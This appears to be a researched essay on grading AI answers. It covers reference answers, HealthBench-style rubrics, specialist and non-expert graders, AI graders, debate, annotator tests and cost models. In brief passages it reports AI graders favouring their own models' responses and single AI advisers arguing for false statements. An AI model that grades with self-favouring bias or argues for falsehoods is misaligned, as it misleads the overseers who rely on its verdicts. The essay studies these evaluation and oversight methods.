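People can grade outside their own field if they have a good reference answer. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions using the official answers and the relevant legal documents. Their grades agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, and they considered special legal expertise unnecessary. But kappa only measures agreement between graders, so it doesn't show that a lawyer would have given the same grades.

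Grading against a reference answer can lead graders to reject good answers that the reference doesn't mention. In a set of 624 answers, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that grading against references wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. If the reference for the shingles question mentions only valaciclovir, a grader might reject a suitable dose of another antiviral. A sensible rule is to accept answers that match the reference and look for independent evidence on the rest.

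Reference answers can also be wrong. A trial run of *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test on Islamic scholarship, turned up 462 suspicious questions. Experts corrected 112 of them, and 78 of the corrections changed or completed the reference answer. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the expert-written benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Ordinary graders can't tell which reference answers are wrong, so they would mark some correct answers as incorrect.

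### From "a specialist would notice" to "anyone can check"

A rubric can allow for more than one good answer, but only if its criteria contain the knowledge that graders lack. A pharmacist might need several drafts of a criterion to get the shingles dose right.

| Draft criterion | What remains wrong with it |
|---|---|
| The dose is appropriate for this patient | The grader has to know the dosing rule |
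| The dose is lower than usual because of the kidney disease | 1,000 mg twice a day would pass, but is still too much |
| The answer recommends 1,000 mg of valaciclovir once a day | It rejects every other antiviral |
| Valaciclovir passes only at 1,000 mg once a day. If the answer recommends another antiviral or none, ask a pharmacist | It covers only the antiviral |

With the last draft of the criterion, an ordinary grader multiplies two 500 mg tablets by three doses a day, gets 3,000 mg and fails the answer. But the criterion applies only to this patient. For someone with healthier kidneys, the pharmacist would have to write a new criterion or give the grader the whole dosing table.

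### How HealthBench works

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applies the same idea to 5,000 health conversations. It has more than 48,000 criteria, and 262 physicians from 60 countries worked on it, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language model generated most of the conversations from material that physicians had listed. The developers filtered the conversations for relevance, realism and consistency, and physicians then wrote criteria for each one.

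Each criterion carries positive points for something the answer should contain or negative points for an error or a risk. A grader, normally an AI model, decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion. The score for a conversation is

points for all criteria met ÷ total positive points available.

The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, or zero if the average is negative.

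Inspect Evals illustrates this with a woman who is afraid to start insulin. Four desirable features, such as safety instructions and a response to the fear of needles, are worth 5, 7, 6 and 4 points, for a total of 22. An answer loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for an overly complex explanation. An answer with all four features and an invented fact gets (22 − 8)/22, or 64%. One that invents nothing but leaves out the safety instructions gets (22 − 7)/22, or 68%. The two answers get nearly the same score even though they need very different corrections.

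Several physicians validated 34 "consensus" criteria, which recur across conversations and cover critical behaviours such as sending someone to emergency care. OpenAI used these criteria to test its AI grader, GPT-4.1, against 60,896 grades that physicians had given to 29,511 responses. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. Random guessing would score about 0.5. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reproduced the result on a sample, with a score of 0.707. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the grader did at least as well as the average physician in five of seven themes.

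That check is reassuring about the consensus criteria, but they made up only 15% of the 41,180 criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* applied. Physicians had written the rest for particular conversations.

Physicians don't always agree on whether an answer meets a criterion either. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), pairs of physicians graded the same responses using a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench and agreed on 75.6% of judgments (a kappa of 0.51). Some criteria may still leave too much to the grader's judgment, as the first draft in the table above does.

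### What newer versions changed

HealthBench Professional (2026) covers conversations with clinicians, while those in HealthBench are mostly with patients. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that physicians wrote the conversations and criteria and settled disagreements in several stages. The rubrics average about two criteria per conversation (1,135 for 525 conversations), compared with more than nine in HealthBench. MentalHealthBench has 5,262 criteria, 39% of them penalties, for 1,215 conversations in eleven languages.

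In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had five AI models look for faults in the HealthBench Professional criteria. A majority of the models flagged 21% of the criteria as "ungrounded", meaning that the grader has to verify a fact without being given it. In these cases, the specialist's knowledge hasn't reached the grader. The percentage is rough because the models often disagreed about which criteria were faulty.

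Many criteria also bundle several requirements with wording such as "at least one of the following". Among 219 such criteria, Dixit and Hosseini found 52 cases in which a response met exactly one requirement and got full points. When they split the bundles into separate criteria, scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 percentage points, but the ranking of six models didn't change. The lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate, because a physician may well have meant that one of the items was enough.

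Knowledge in a rubric can also be wrong for another country. In one HealthBench case about cough syrup, replacing the foreign brand with a Japanese one would have made the rubric penalise a true statement about the Japanese product's ingredients. Hisada and colleagues compared their adapted rubrics with a plain machine translation. On the criteria they had modified, 17.7% of verdicts differed between the two versions, compared with 7.3% when the grader repeated its work. The two versions still ranked 18 models similarly, so someone who looked only at the ranking could have missed the problem.

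Outdated criteria are a similar risk. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for not linking its criteria to medical evidence or explaining their weights. If criteria aren't linked to the guidelines behind them, it is hard to know which ones to revise when a guideline changes.

### Who writes useful criteria?

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2024) compared the criteria that five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten lay users and five language models wrote for the same tasks. All of them wrote criteria after reading the task, then revised them after seeing three AI answers.

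For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian required less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value for both fibre and protein, which anyone with the packet can check. A lay user wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts listed. One model's criterion was that the explanation "includes a detailed assessment" of the added sugars, which leaves the grader to decide what a correct assessment is.

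The models' criteria mostly restated the task. Lay users cared more about layout, plain language and cost, which experts can overlook. The experts often wrote their most informative criteria before they saw any answers. Once they had seen answers, all three groups drifted towards features the answers already contained, which is a good reason to get a specialist's criteria before showing them any answers. But the study didn't test whether graders who used the experts' criteria caught more errors.

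Specialists can also find the job difficult. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026), a researcher spent 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts tired of repetitive tasks, and some struggled to design criteria because they knew little about AI. The team ended up writing criteria with them.

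Another approach is to interview specialists while they judge real outputs. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, which builds evaluations of this kind, asks experts what they noticed and what would have changed their minds. Its staff turn the recurring reasons into written standards, have other experts apply them, and revise any standard that causes persistent disagreement. When two experts used the standards to judge the neutrality of AI answers about news, their agreement reached an alpha of 0.72. An AI grader reached an F1 of 0.86 against the experts' consensus. But the people who applied the standards were experts, so these results don't show that ordinary graders could apply them.

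Models can do much of the drafting if specialists check the drafts. The specialists who worked with Hisada and colleagues kept a model's proposal for 81% of the criteria and wrote 4% from scratch. In *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians revised model-written rubrics for 7,034 medical questions, and a second physician checked each revision. The physicians' work took 632 hours and cost about $15,200, or roughly five minutes and $2 per rubric.

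### Errors that nobody foresaw

Suppose an answer gives the correct dose of valaciclovir and then recommends ibuprofen for the pain. Ibuprofen can further damage failing kidneys, but the answer still meets the pharmacist's final criterion. A rubric covers only the errors its writer thought of, so an unusual wrong answer can get full marks.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had a model insert one error into an otherwise unchanged medical answer, then had an AI grader score both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. In one example, the altered answer contained a hundredfold overdose, and the two scores were indistinguishable. Doctors and other clinical reviewers examined a sample of the errors, and in 80% of their reviews they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

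On HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third benchmark, the rubrics most often gave the original and altered answers the same score. Farrow and colleagues summarise the results as the share of pairs in which the original answer scored higher, counting each tie as half. A useless rubric would get 0.5 and a perfect one 1. HealthBench got 0.599, and HealthBench Professional did little better than chance. A rubric could get 0.6 by scoring the original higher in 30% of pairs, the altered answer higher in 10%, and both the same in the other 60%.

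Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected worst, although the reviewers agreed strongly that these errors could change treatment. Ties were also the most common result with two other AI graders, which suggests that the rubrics were the main problem. However, the errors were artificial, and nobody had confirmed that the original answers were correct.

One way to pass on specialists' knowledge is to write more specific criteria. On HealthBench, criteria written for a particular question distinguished the two versions better than generic ones, but only modestly (0.61 against 0.54). Specific criteria help when they state the fact that the error changes. In a separate test with very detailed rubrics, removing the criteria that checked facts raised the share of ties on the hardest errors from 4% to 39%.

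Another way to pass on specialists' knowledge is to add a general criterion for each known type of error. With these criteria, the AI grader caught 91% of invented evidence and 62% of treatment errors, but it also flagged many real studies as invented, especially recent ones. A person who can search for the studies should raise fewer false alarms.

An open comment field lets graders report an error that no criterion mentions. Forum AI's standards include such a field for each rating. Ordinary graders might comment that an answer gives two different course lengths, but they probably wouldn't notice that ibuprofen is dangerous for this patient. Comment fields therefore help mainly with unforeseen effort-limited errors, and a specialist still has to audit some answers without the rubric to find those that take knowledge.

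The project can then add what the specialist found to the rubric and regrade the earlier answers. OpenAI seems to do something similar. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses and that their feedback becomes rubrics.

Detailed rubrics can bring other graders' scores close to those of specialists. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared automatic scores for health advice with those of six clinical experts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, an AI grader given general principles reached 0.29, and one given a tree of yes-or-no criteria reached 0.88. A grader can agree closely with experts on typical answers and still miss the rare one that recommends an overdose.

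HealthBench's results for physicians look less reassuring. Inspect Evals lists a score of 0.13 for answers that physicians wrote without AI, compared with 0.49 for the AI models of April 2025. Physicians' answers may be shorter, and 39% of the criteria concern completeness, so a sound but brief answer could score badly. But length may not explain the whole gap, because when OpenAI later asked physicians to compare answers directly, they rated a newer model's answers above those of physicians who had unlimited time.

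### Access to sources

A source can help with errors that no rubric mentions, but the grader has to find the relevant passage and understand how it applies. For the shingles answer, that means finding the dosing table in the drug's label and choosing the row for this patient's kidney function. Open web search helps less than a chosen source, as GPQA's non-experts showed.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which kind of help works best. People hired through Prolific judged whether sentences from Google's Gemini model were accurate. Those working alone with web access were right 75% of the time. Others also saw material from an AI fact-checker, and the researchers varied how much.

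People judged the sentences that the fact-checker was least sure about, and it handled the rest alone. Search results and quoted evidence helped people when the fact-checker was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. When people also saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. Giving people the evidence raised accuracy across all sentences from 89.3% to 91.3%.

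As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the fuller forms of help made them less accurate. A project that gives graders such a tool should therefore keep testing it on sentences with known answers.

### Critiques and debate

A critique shows an ordinary grader where to look, so one sentence from a pharmacist or a model can save a long search. But the critique may be wrong, and the grader may believe it. In a debate, two critics defend opposite answers, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

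Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Non-experts chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser instead argued for one statement, sometimes the false one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

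The debate result is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had about half of the participants start with a false belief about the topic, which helps explain why accuracy began below the 50% expected from guessing. The five experiments with people averaged about 100 participants each, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. When the final question was about a related point the debate hadn't covered, accuracy rose by 8 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Groups that took a weighted vote did better, going from 45.8% to 65.3%.

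Debate sometimes misled AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.068). When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar judges discuss a question, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. The pattern reversed when the judges were more varied.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation from tests on code and logic problems. Critiques helped an AI judge only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In three of the five pairs of models, both conditions were met and the judge improved. In the other two, the judge checked far less once it had a critique to read, and didn't improve. A single critique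 gave most of the benefit of a full debate, so a project could start with one critique and require graders to name the evidence that confirmed or refuted it.

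## When can an AI model grade in a specialist's place?

In the simplest setup, an AI grader's prompt contains instructions, a scoring scale, the question and the answer to be graded. Other setups also supply a reference answer, or let the model search the web and run code.

AI graders change which errors are hard to find. A model can read the thousandth answer as closely as the first, so it is practical to have one check every sum. It can also recall far more medicine and law than an ordinary grader. A current model may well be able to recall that kidney disease changes the dose in the shingles answer, so an error that ordinary graders lack the knowledge to find can be easy for the AI to find.

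The advantage shrinks if the AI grader was trained on much the same text as the model that wrote the answer. If most of that text predates Shingrix, the model may give Zostavax as the current shingles vaccine, and the grader may mark that correct.

### AI graders against professionals and non-experts

OpenAI's GDPval directly compares an AI grader with specialists. The grader, which Patwardhan and colleagues based on GPT-5, agreed with the human professionals 66% of the time, while the professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time. Two verdicts counted as half agreement if only one of them was a tie.

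The gap is larger than it looks, because two graders who picked winners at random would agree about half the time. Above that baseline, the AI grader achieved about three-quarters as much agreement as the professionals did.

The AI grader agreed less closely with the professionals on work by OpenAI's own stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this fits other evidence that models often favour their own responses. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't assess them reliably, for example when the task needed internet access or a programming language other than Python. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading this test.

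*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared AI graders with ordinary people on school essays and answers to specialised biology questions, using experts' scores as the standard. Three administrative assistants graded the essays, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded the biology answers. Both groups used the same rubrics as the AI and couldn't search the web.

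On the essays, the non-experts' scores differed from the experts' by an average of about 16% of the scale, while GPT-4.1's scores differed by about 3 percentage points less. On the biology answers, the raw averages were 18.7% for the non-experts and 13.4% for GPT-4.1, but by a more conservative estimate the gap was only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. Dev and colleagues estimate that the AI took less than a thousandth as much time and money.

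This is better evidence for replacing ordinary graders than for replacing specialists. Biologists had written up to 22 criteria for each biology question, so the rubric already contained much of the specialist knowledge. The biology answers also came from Mistral-7B, a small model whose mistakes were probably easier to notice than those of a leading model.

More elaborate prompts often made the AI graders worse. On a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error was about 10% with the original rubric and 44% after a model rewrote the rubric in more detail. A project should therefore test a simple prompt before developing a complicated one.

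### AI reviews against well-paid experts

A reviewer of a scientific manuscript has to find problems that nobody has listed in advance. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard. They used 134 reviews of 124 manuscripts from a service that pays outside experts well to help authors before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

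Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search. The AI reviews won the large majority of comparisons and contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human reviewers' rate.

The main judge was another AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. At first, GPT-5.5 saw only the two reviews, so it couldn't check their criticisms against the manuscript. When King and Worthington later gave it the manuscripts too, it preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

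Using a judge from a different company avoids the most obvious form of favouritism, but models from different companies may still rate the same criticisms highly. Three former journal editors, who didn't know which reviews were AI-written, also mostly preferred the AI reviews, but they judged only 10 of the pairs.

The study is strong evidence that a model can write feedback that both an AI judge and experienced editors value. It doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knew how many errors each manuscript contained. Other comparisons from 2026 had mixed results. Dolan mentions one at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and another at a cardiology journal in which two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

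### What 45 scientists thought of AI reviews

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 specialists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models, which had access to the supplementary files and code as well as the manuscript. Each specialist worked in the paper's subfield and judged whether a criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the evidence supported it.

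| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but more of its criticisms met all three standards. One reason may be that the AI reviewers could list at most five criticisms, while people averaged almost nine and could include minor ones. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's at least as good as the best human's in 49% of cases.

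The AI reviewers did well on errors that take patience to find. The scientists praised them for checking statistical assumptions and for reading the submitted code, which revealed bugs that the manuscript didn't show. One scientist admitted to rarely reading code because it takes so long.

The models' most common weakness was unfamiliarity with a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. The details were missing, and expecting them is reasonable in general, but a specialist explained that researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, keep such information internal and nobody expects them to publish it.

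AI reviewers also made mistakes that look more like lapses. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air pollution hadn't corrected a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction over several lines. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to details lost when a model has too much to read and summarises earlier material. An AI grader can therefore overlook something in a long document even though it doesn't tire.

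Using several AI reviewers doesn't replace a varied human panel. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two AI reviewers of the same paper, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. All three AI reviewers together raised 59% of the human criticisms that met all three standards. Human reviewers also miss much of what their colleagues notice. One raised only 26% of another's criticisms, about the same share as one AI reviewer did (27%). Of the AI reviewers' criticisms, 26% had no human counterpart, and most of these were correct. Adding an AI reviewer to a human panel therefore looks more useful than replacing the panel.

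Kim and colleagues also tested whether models could grade the criticisms in the scientists' place. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists on correctness 87.9% of the time, while two scientists agreed with each other 85.8% of the time. This is weak evidence that the model can replace the scientists, because most of the criticisms were correct. A grader who approved every criticism would probably have agreed with the scientists about 85% of the time without detecting any of the bad ones.

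### Questions the grader can't answer

An AI grader is most likely to fail where it lacks the knowledge to answer the question itself. The 2025 paper *No Free Labels* tested this with 1,200 AI answers that people had labelled, including answers to new finance questions. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper, reports that AI graders did poorly on questions they couldn't answer. They agreed with people far more, and favoured their own answers less, when given a good human-written reference answer. This suggests that missing knowledge caused many of the errors, since difficulty alone wouldn't explain why a reference helped so much.

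*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives more precise figures from 500 pairs of items. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of correct items the grader passes, so guessing scores 0.5. An AI grader scored 0.645 unaided, 0.852 with the relevant knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer. Part of the last gain is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference.

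A reference answer helps only if the grader follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) deliberately swapped in unexpected reference answers and found that AI graders often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training. The same conflict can arise when real knowledge changes, so a pharmacist who updates a reference answer to match a new guideline should check that the AI grader doesn't keep rewarding the old advice.

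The grader needs to know more than the model it grades. Suppose, for example, that a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 10 wrong. An equally accurate AI grader answers the same questions and flags every answer that differs from its own.

| Questions both get wrong | Errors the grader catches | Correct answers it flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected if their mistakes are independent) | 9 | 9 |
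| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The more mistakes the two models share, the fewer errors the grader catches. In each case where the grader flags answers, half the flags are false alarms, so a specialist still has to decide which model is right. A real grader may do better, because checking an answer can be easier than producing one.

Researchers sometimes use a small set of expert labels to estimate an AI grader's bias and correct its other verdicts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, a 2025 conference paper, proves that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half. A project that would need 1,000 expert labels without an AI grader would still need at least 500 with such a grader. This limit matters most for the newest models, which may know more than any available grader.

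Combining several AI graders helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 mistakes that one AI grader made on HealthBench. Three language models repeated the wrong verdict 56% of the time, about twice the 28% expected if their mistakes were independent. Some of the 92 could instead be errors in the human labels, which would also make the models agree with one another.

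*GPBam* (2026), a German law exam for AI models, gives three AI graders from different developers a reference solution and takes the median of their scores. This limits the influence of one unusually strict or lenient grader, but not of a mistake that two of them share. *GPBam* also tests the graders by having them score the reference solution itself, a solution to a different case and an answer that only repeats the facts of the case. A grader that scores the wrong case's solution highly is unreliable, but one that passes these easy tests may still miss a subtle legal error.

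### Closer to non-experts than to experts

AI graders may know a field's facts and still grade more like non-experts than experts. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with human graders on 20 datasets. Where people had rated items on a scale, every model's ratings correlated more with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features. The experts' tasks may also have been harder, since the two groups seem to have rated different datasets.

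Having a model reason more is the closest equivalent to having it make more effort, but it doesn't necessarily help. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models label texts in finance, law and biomedicine using the guidelines written for human experts. Without special reasoning techniques, the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched the experts' labels 68.7% of the time on average, ranging from 47% on one legal task to 86.5% on another. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the average to 67.3%. Models trained to reason at length were significantly better in only a few comparisons. These results are better explained by a lack of knowledge than by a lack of effort, although unclear guidelines could also explain them.

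Experts and models can notice the same fault but weigh it differently, as in an example from the Thai bar exam. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a candidate reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the decisive legal provision, an exception for people who act in good faith. One examiner gave the answer 1 point for this reason, but two others gave it 7 and 8. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all noticed the missing citation and gave 5.5 or 6. Their scores are close to the examiners' average of 5.3, but far from the 1 given by the examiner who considered the omission decisive.

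The older evidence against AI graders is partly out of date. Dev and colleagues cite a comparison by Szymanski and colleagues, first posted in 2024 and involving experts in dietetics and mental health, as evidence that AI graders match experts poorly in specialised fields. Models have improved greatly since then, and in Kim and colleagues' study, specialists rated many AI criticisms as highly as those of the best human reviewers. But the answers that need grading have improved too, so the remaining errors are probably harder to find. The newer examples from physics and law suggest that a model may now know the relevant fact but misjudge how much it matters.

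### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding whether an AI grader may replace a project's human graders. The test checks whether the AI is about as good a member of the grading group as the people in it.

1. At least three people grade the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the AI.
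2. The project leaves out one person. For each item, it checks whether the AI's grade or that person's grade is closer to the grades of the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
3. It calculates the share of items on which the AI was at least as close, and the same share for the person.
4. It tests whether the AI's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the savings from using AI, so it can be larger if the AI would replace expensive specialists.
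5. It repeats this for each person. The AI passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose the AI is at least as close as the first person on 88% of items, and the first person is at least as close as the AI on 90%. With an allowance of 20 percentage points, we have to show that the AI's true share is less than 20 points below the person's, which is easy with these numbers.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination passed. This shows that some AI grader is often good enough. But a project that tries many combinations should test the best one again on new items, because its result may be partly due to luck.

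Low agreement among the people weakens the test. Suppose three people grade items as right or wrong by flipping coins, and so does the AI. On 87.5% of items, counting ties, the AI would match the other two people at least as well as the left-out person does, and the same would be true in reverse. With 100 items and the same allowance, the AI would almost certainly pass, although none of the grades would mean anything. A pass against people who rarely agree shows only that the AI is about as unreliable as they are. Almaghout and colleagues give this warning about their own translation data, where people often marked different errors.

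High agreement also doesn't guarantee a useful result when errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 passages contain an error, and three specialists find all 10 without a false alarm. An AI that never flags anything agrees with them on the other 90 passages. Its share is 90% and each specialist's is 100%, so it passes with a 20-point allowance despite finding no errors. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test for imbalanced labels. A project could also run the test separately on the passages that contain errors, where this AI would score zero.

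The original test requires the same people to grade every item, which is difficult when specialists have little time. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws human grades for a sample of items, replaces one grade per item with the AI's, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. About 100 items are often enough. In its experiments on real data, models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

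Both tests measure agreement with the chosen people, so what a pass means depends on who they are. If three ordinary graders all miss the dose error in the shingles answer, an AI that catches it scores worse than they do on that passage. If three pharmacists set the standard, catching the error counts in the AI's favour. A team that wants to replace specialists with an AI should run the test with specialists. It should also plant errors and measure how often the AI catches each kind.

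## How do stakes and verifiability decide who should grade?

Which graders a project should pay for depends on what each kind of grader catches, but also on the stakes and on verifiability. The stakes are the loss when an error gets through. A $60 specialist is worth the money for checking a prescription but not a hotel slogan. Verifiability is how easily and conclusively someone can check the output. An error that anyone can look up may not need a specialist.

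### The expected-cost rule

The best design is the one with the lowest expected cost per output:

expected cost = grading cost + expected loss from missed errors + cost of false alarms.

The expected loss from each kind of error is how often it occurs, times the chance that the graders miss it, times the harm it does if they do. The total expected loss is the sum across all kinds of error.

The grading cost should include work that the project pays for but throws away. Hartmann's crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 labelled comments. Hartmann had to pay everyone but kept only the more accurate workers' labels, so 100 usable labels cost $93.33.

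Researchers use similar calculations to choose between automatic systems. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) adds up the cost of calling an expensive, reliable check and the penalties for accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) assigns each mistake a dollar cost, called the "price of error". It finds that if waiting time doesn't matter, models that reason at length are the better choice even when a mistake costs only one cent.

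### A worked case

Suppose that effort-limited errors occur in 20% of outputs and knowledge-limited errors in 5%. Three ordinary graders cost $6 in total. If the project acts on any single flag, as in the earlier example, they catch 92% of the effort-limited errors and 9% of the knowledge-limited ones. One specialist costs $60 and catches 80% of the effort-limited errors and 85% of the knowledge-limited ones. Assume that every missed error costs the same amount, *L*, and that false alarms cost nothing for now.

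The ordinary graders miss 0.20 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.91 = 0.0615 errors per output. The same calculation gives 0.0475 for the specialist. If the project uses both, an error gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.0100 times per output.

| Design | Expected cost | *L* = $100 | *L* = $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary graders | 6 + 0.0615*L* | $12 | $314 |
| One specialist | 60 + 0.0475*L* | $65 | $298 |
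| Both | 66 + 0.0100*L* | $67 | $116 |

At $100 per missed error, the expected loss with no grading would be $25, and the ordinary graders are clearly the best choice. At $5,000 per missed error, using both costs less than half as much as using either alone.

Ordinary graders alone are cheapest here until a missed error costs about $1,170, and above that it is best to use both them and the specialist. The specialist alone is never cheapest, because stakes high enough to justify spending $60 on a specialist also justify another $6 for ordinary graders, who catch most of the slips the specialist misses. A manager who compared only the ordinary graders with the specialist would not hire the specialist until a missed error cost about $3,860, and would then wrongly drop the ordinary graders.

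This depends on slips being worth catching. Suppose a missed slip costs $100 and a missed knowledge-limited error costs $5,000. The crowd alone then costs about $235 per output, the specialist alone about $102, and both together about $100, so adding the crowd to the specialist saves only about $2 per output. If slips did no harm, the specialist alone would be best.

The calculation for using both graders also assumes that the crowd and the specialist miss errors independently within each kind of error. Their misses probably overlap, as they do in other groups of graders. In the worst case, the weaker grader for each kind finds nothing that the stronger one missed. Using both would then cost $184 at *L* = $5,000, which is still the cheapest option, but adding the specialist would save money only when *L* is above about $1,580, instead of $1,170.

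Overlap can be a bigger problem if AI graders do the cheap checking and a stronger AI replaces the specialist. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* combined a cheap AI grader with a stronger one that graded the uncertain cases. In one set of tests, the combination was less accurate than the best single grader in seven of nine comparisons.

False alarms can add a lot to the cost of a crowd. Suppose each output has 20 correct passages and each ordinary grader wrongly flags 3% of them. If the project acts on any flag, it gets about 1.7 false alarms per output. If a specialist at $90 an hour takes two minutes to dismiss each one, that adds about $5 to the crowd's $6. The crowd is still the cheapest design at *L* = $100. If the project instead discards flagged answers without review, each false alarm makes it lose a good answer.

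### What makes an output easy to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei compares the work of checking an answer with the work of producing it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

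Wei also gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write but which any layperson can quickly confirm is working. A layperson can see whether the pages load but not whether the site leaks passwords, so one output can be easy to check in one respect and hard in another.

Writing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance can often make checking easier. Suppose a specialist's reference sheet raises the share of knowledge-limited errors that the three ordinary graders catch from 9% to 60%. Adding the specialist to the crowd is then worth the money only if a missed error costs more than about $2,010, up from $1,170. A project can therefore rely on ordinary graders at higher stakes when outputs are easier to check.

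According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If this is right, models will improve fastest on tasks that are easy to check, and a growing share of the remaining errors will be hard to check. The share of errors that require a specialist could therefore rise even as the total number of errors falls.

There are several ways to settle whether an output is good, and they call for different graders.

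| What settles the matter | Example | Who can grade |
|---|---|---|
| A computation | Whether the number of tablets matches the course | Software, once a person has defined the question |
| A source | Whether a hotel is near the beach | An ordinary grader who has the source |
| Expert consensus | Whether a gap in a proof is serious | Specialists, preferably more than one |
| A later outcome | Whether a new diet improves health | Nobody yet, though specialists can judge the reasoning |
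| The audience's response | Whether a translated novel is absorbing | The intended readers |

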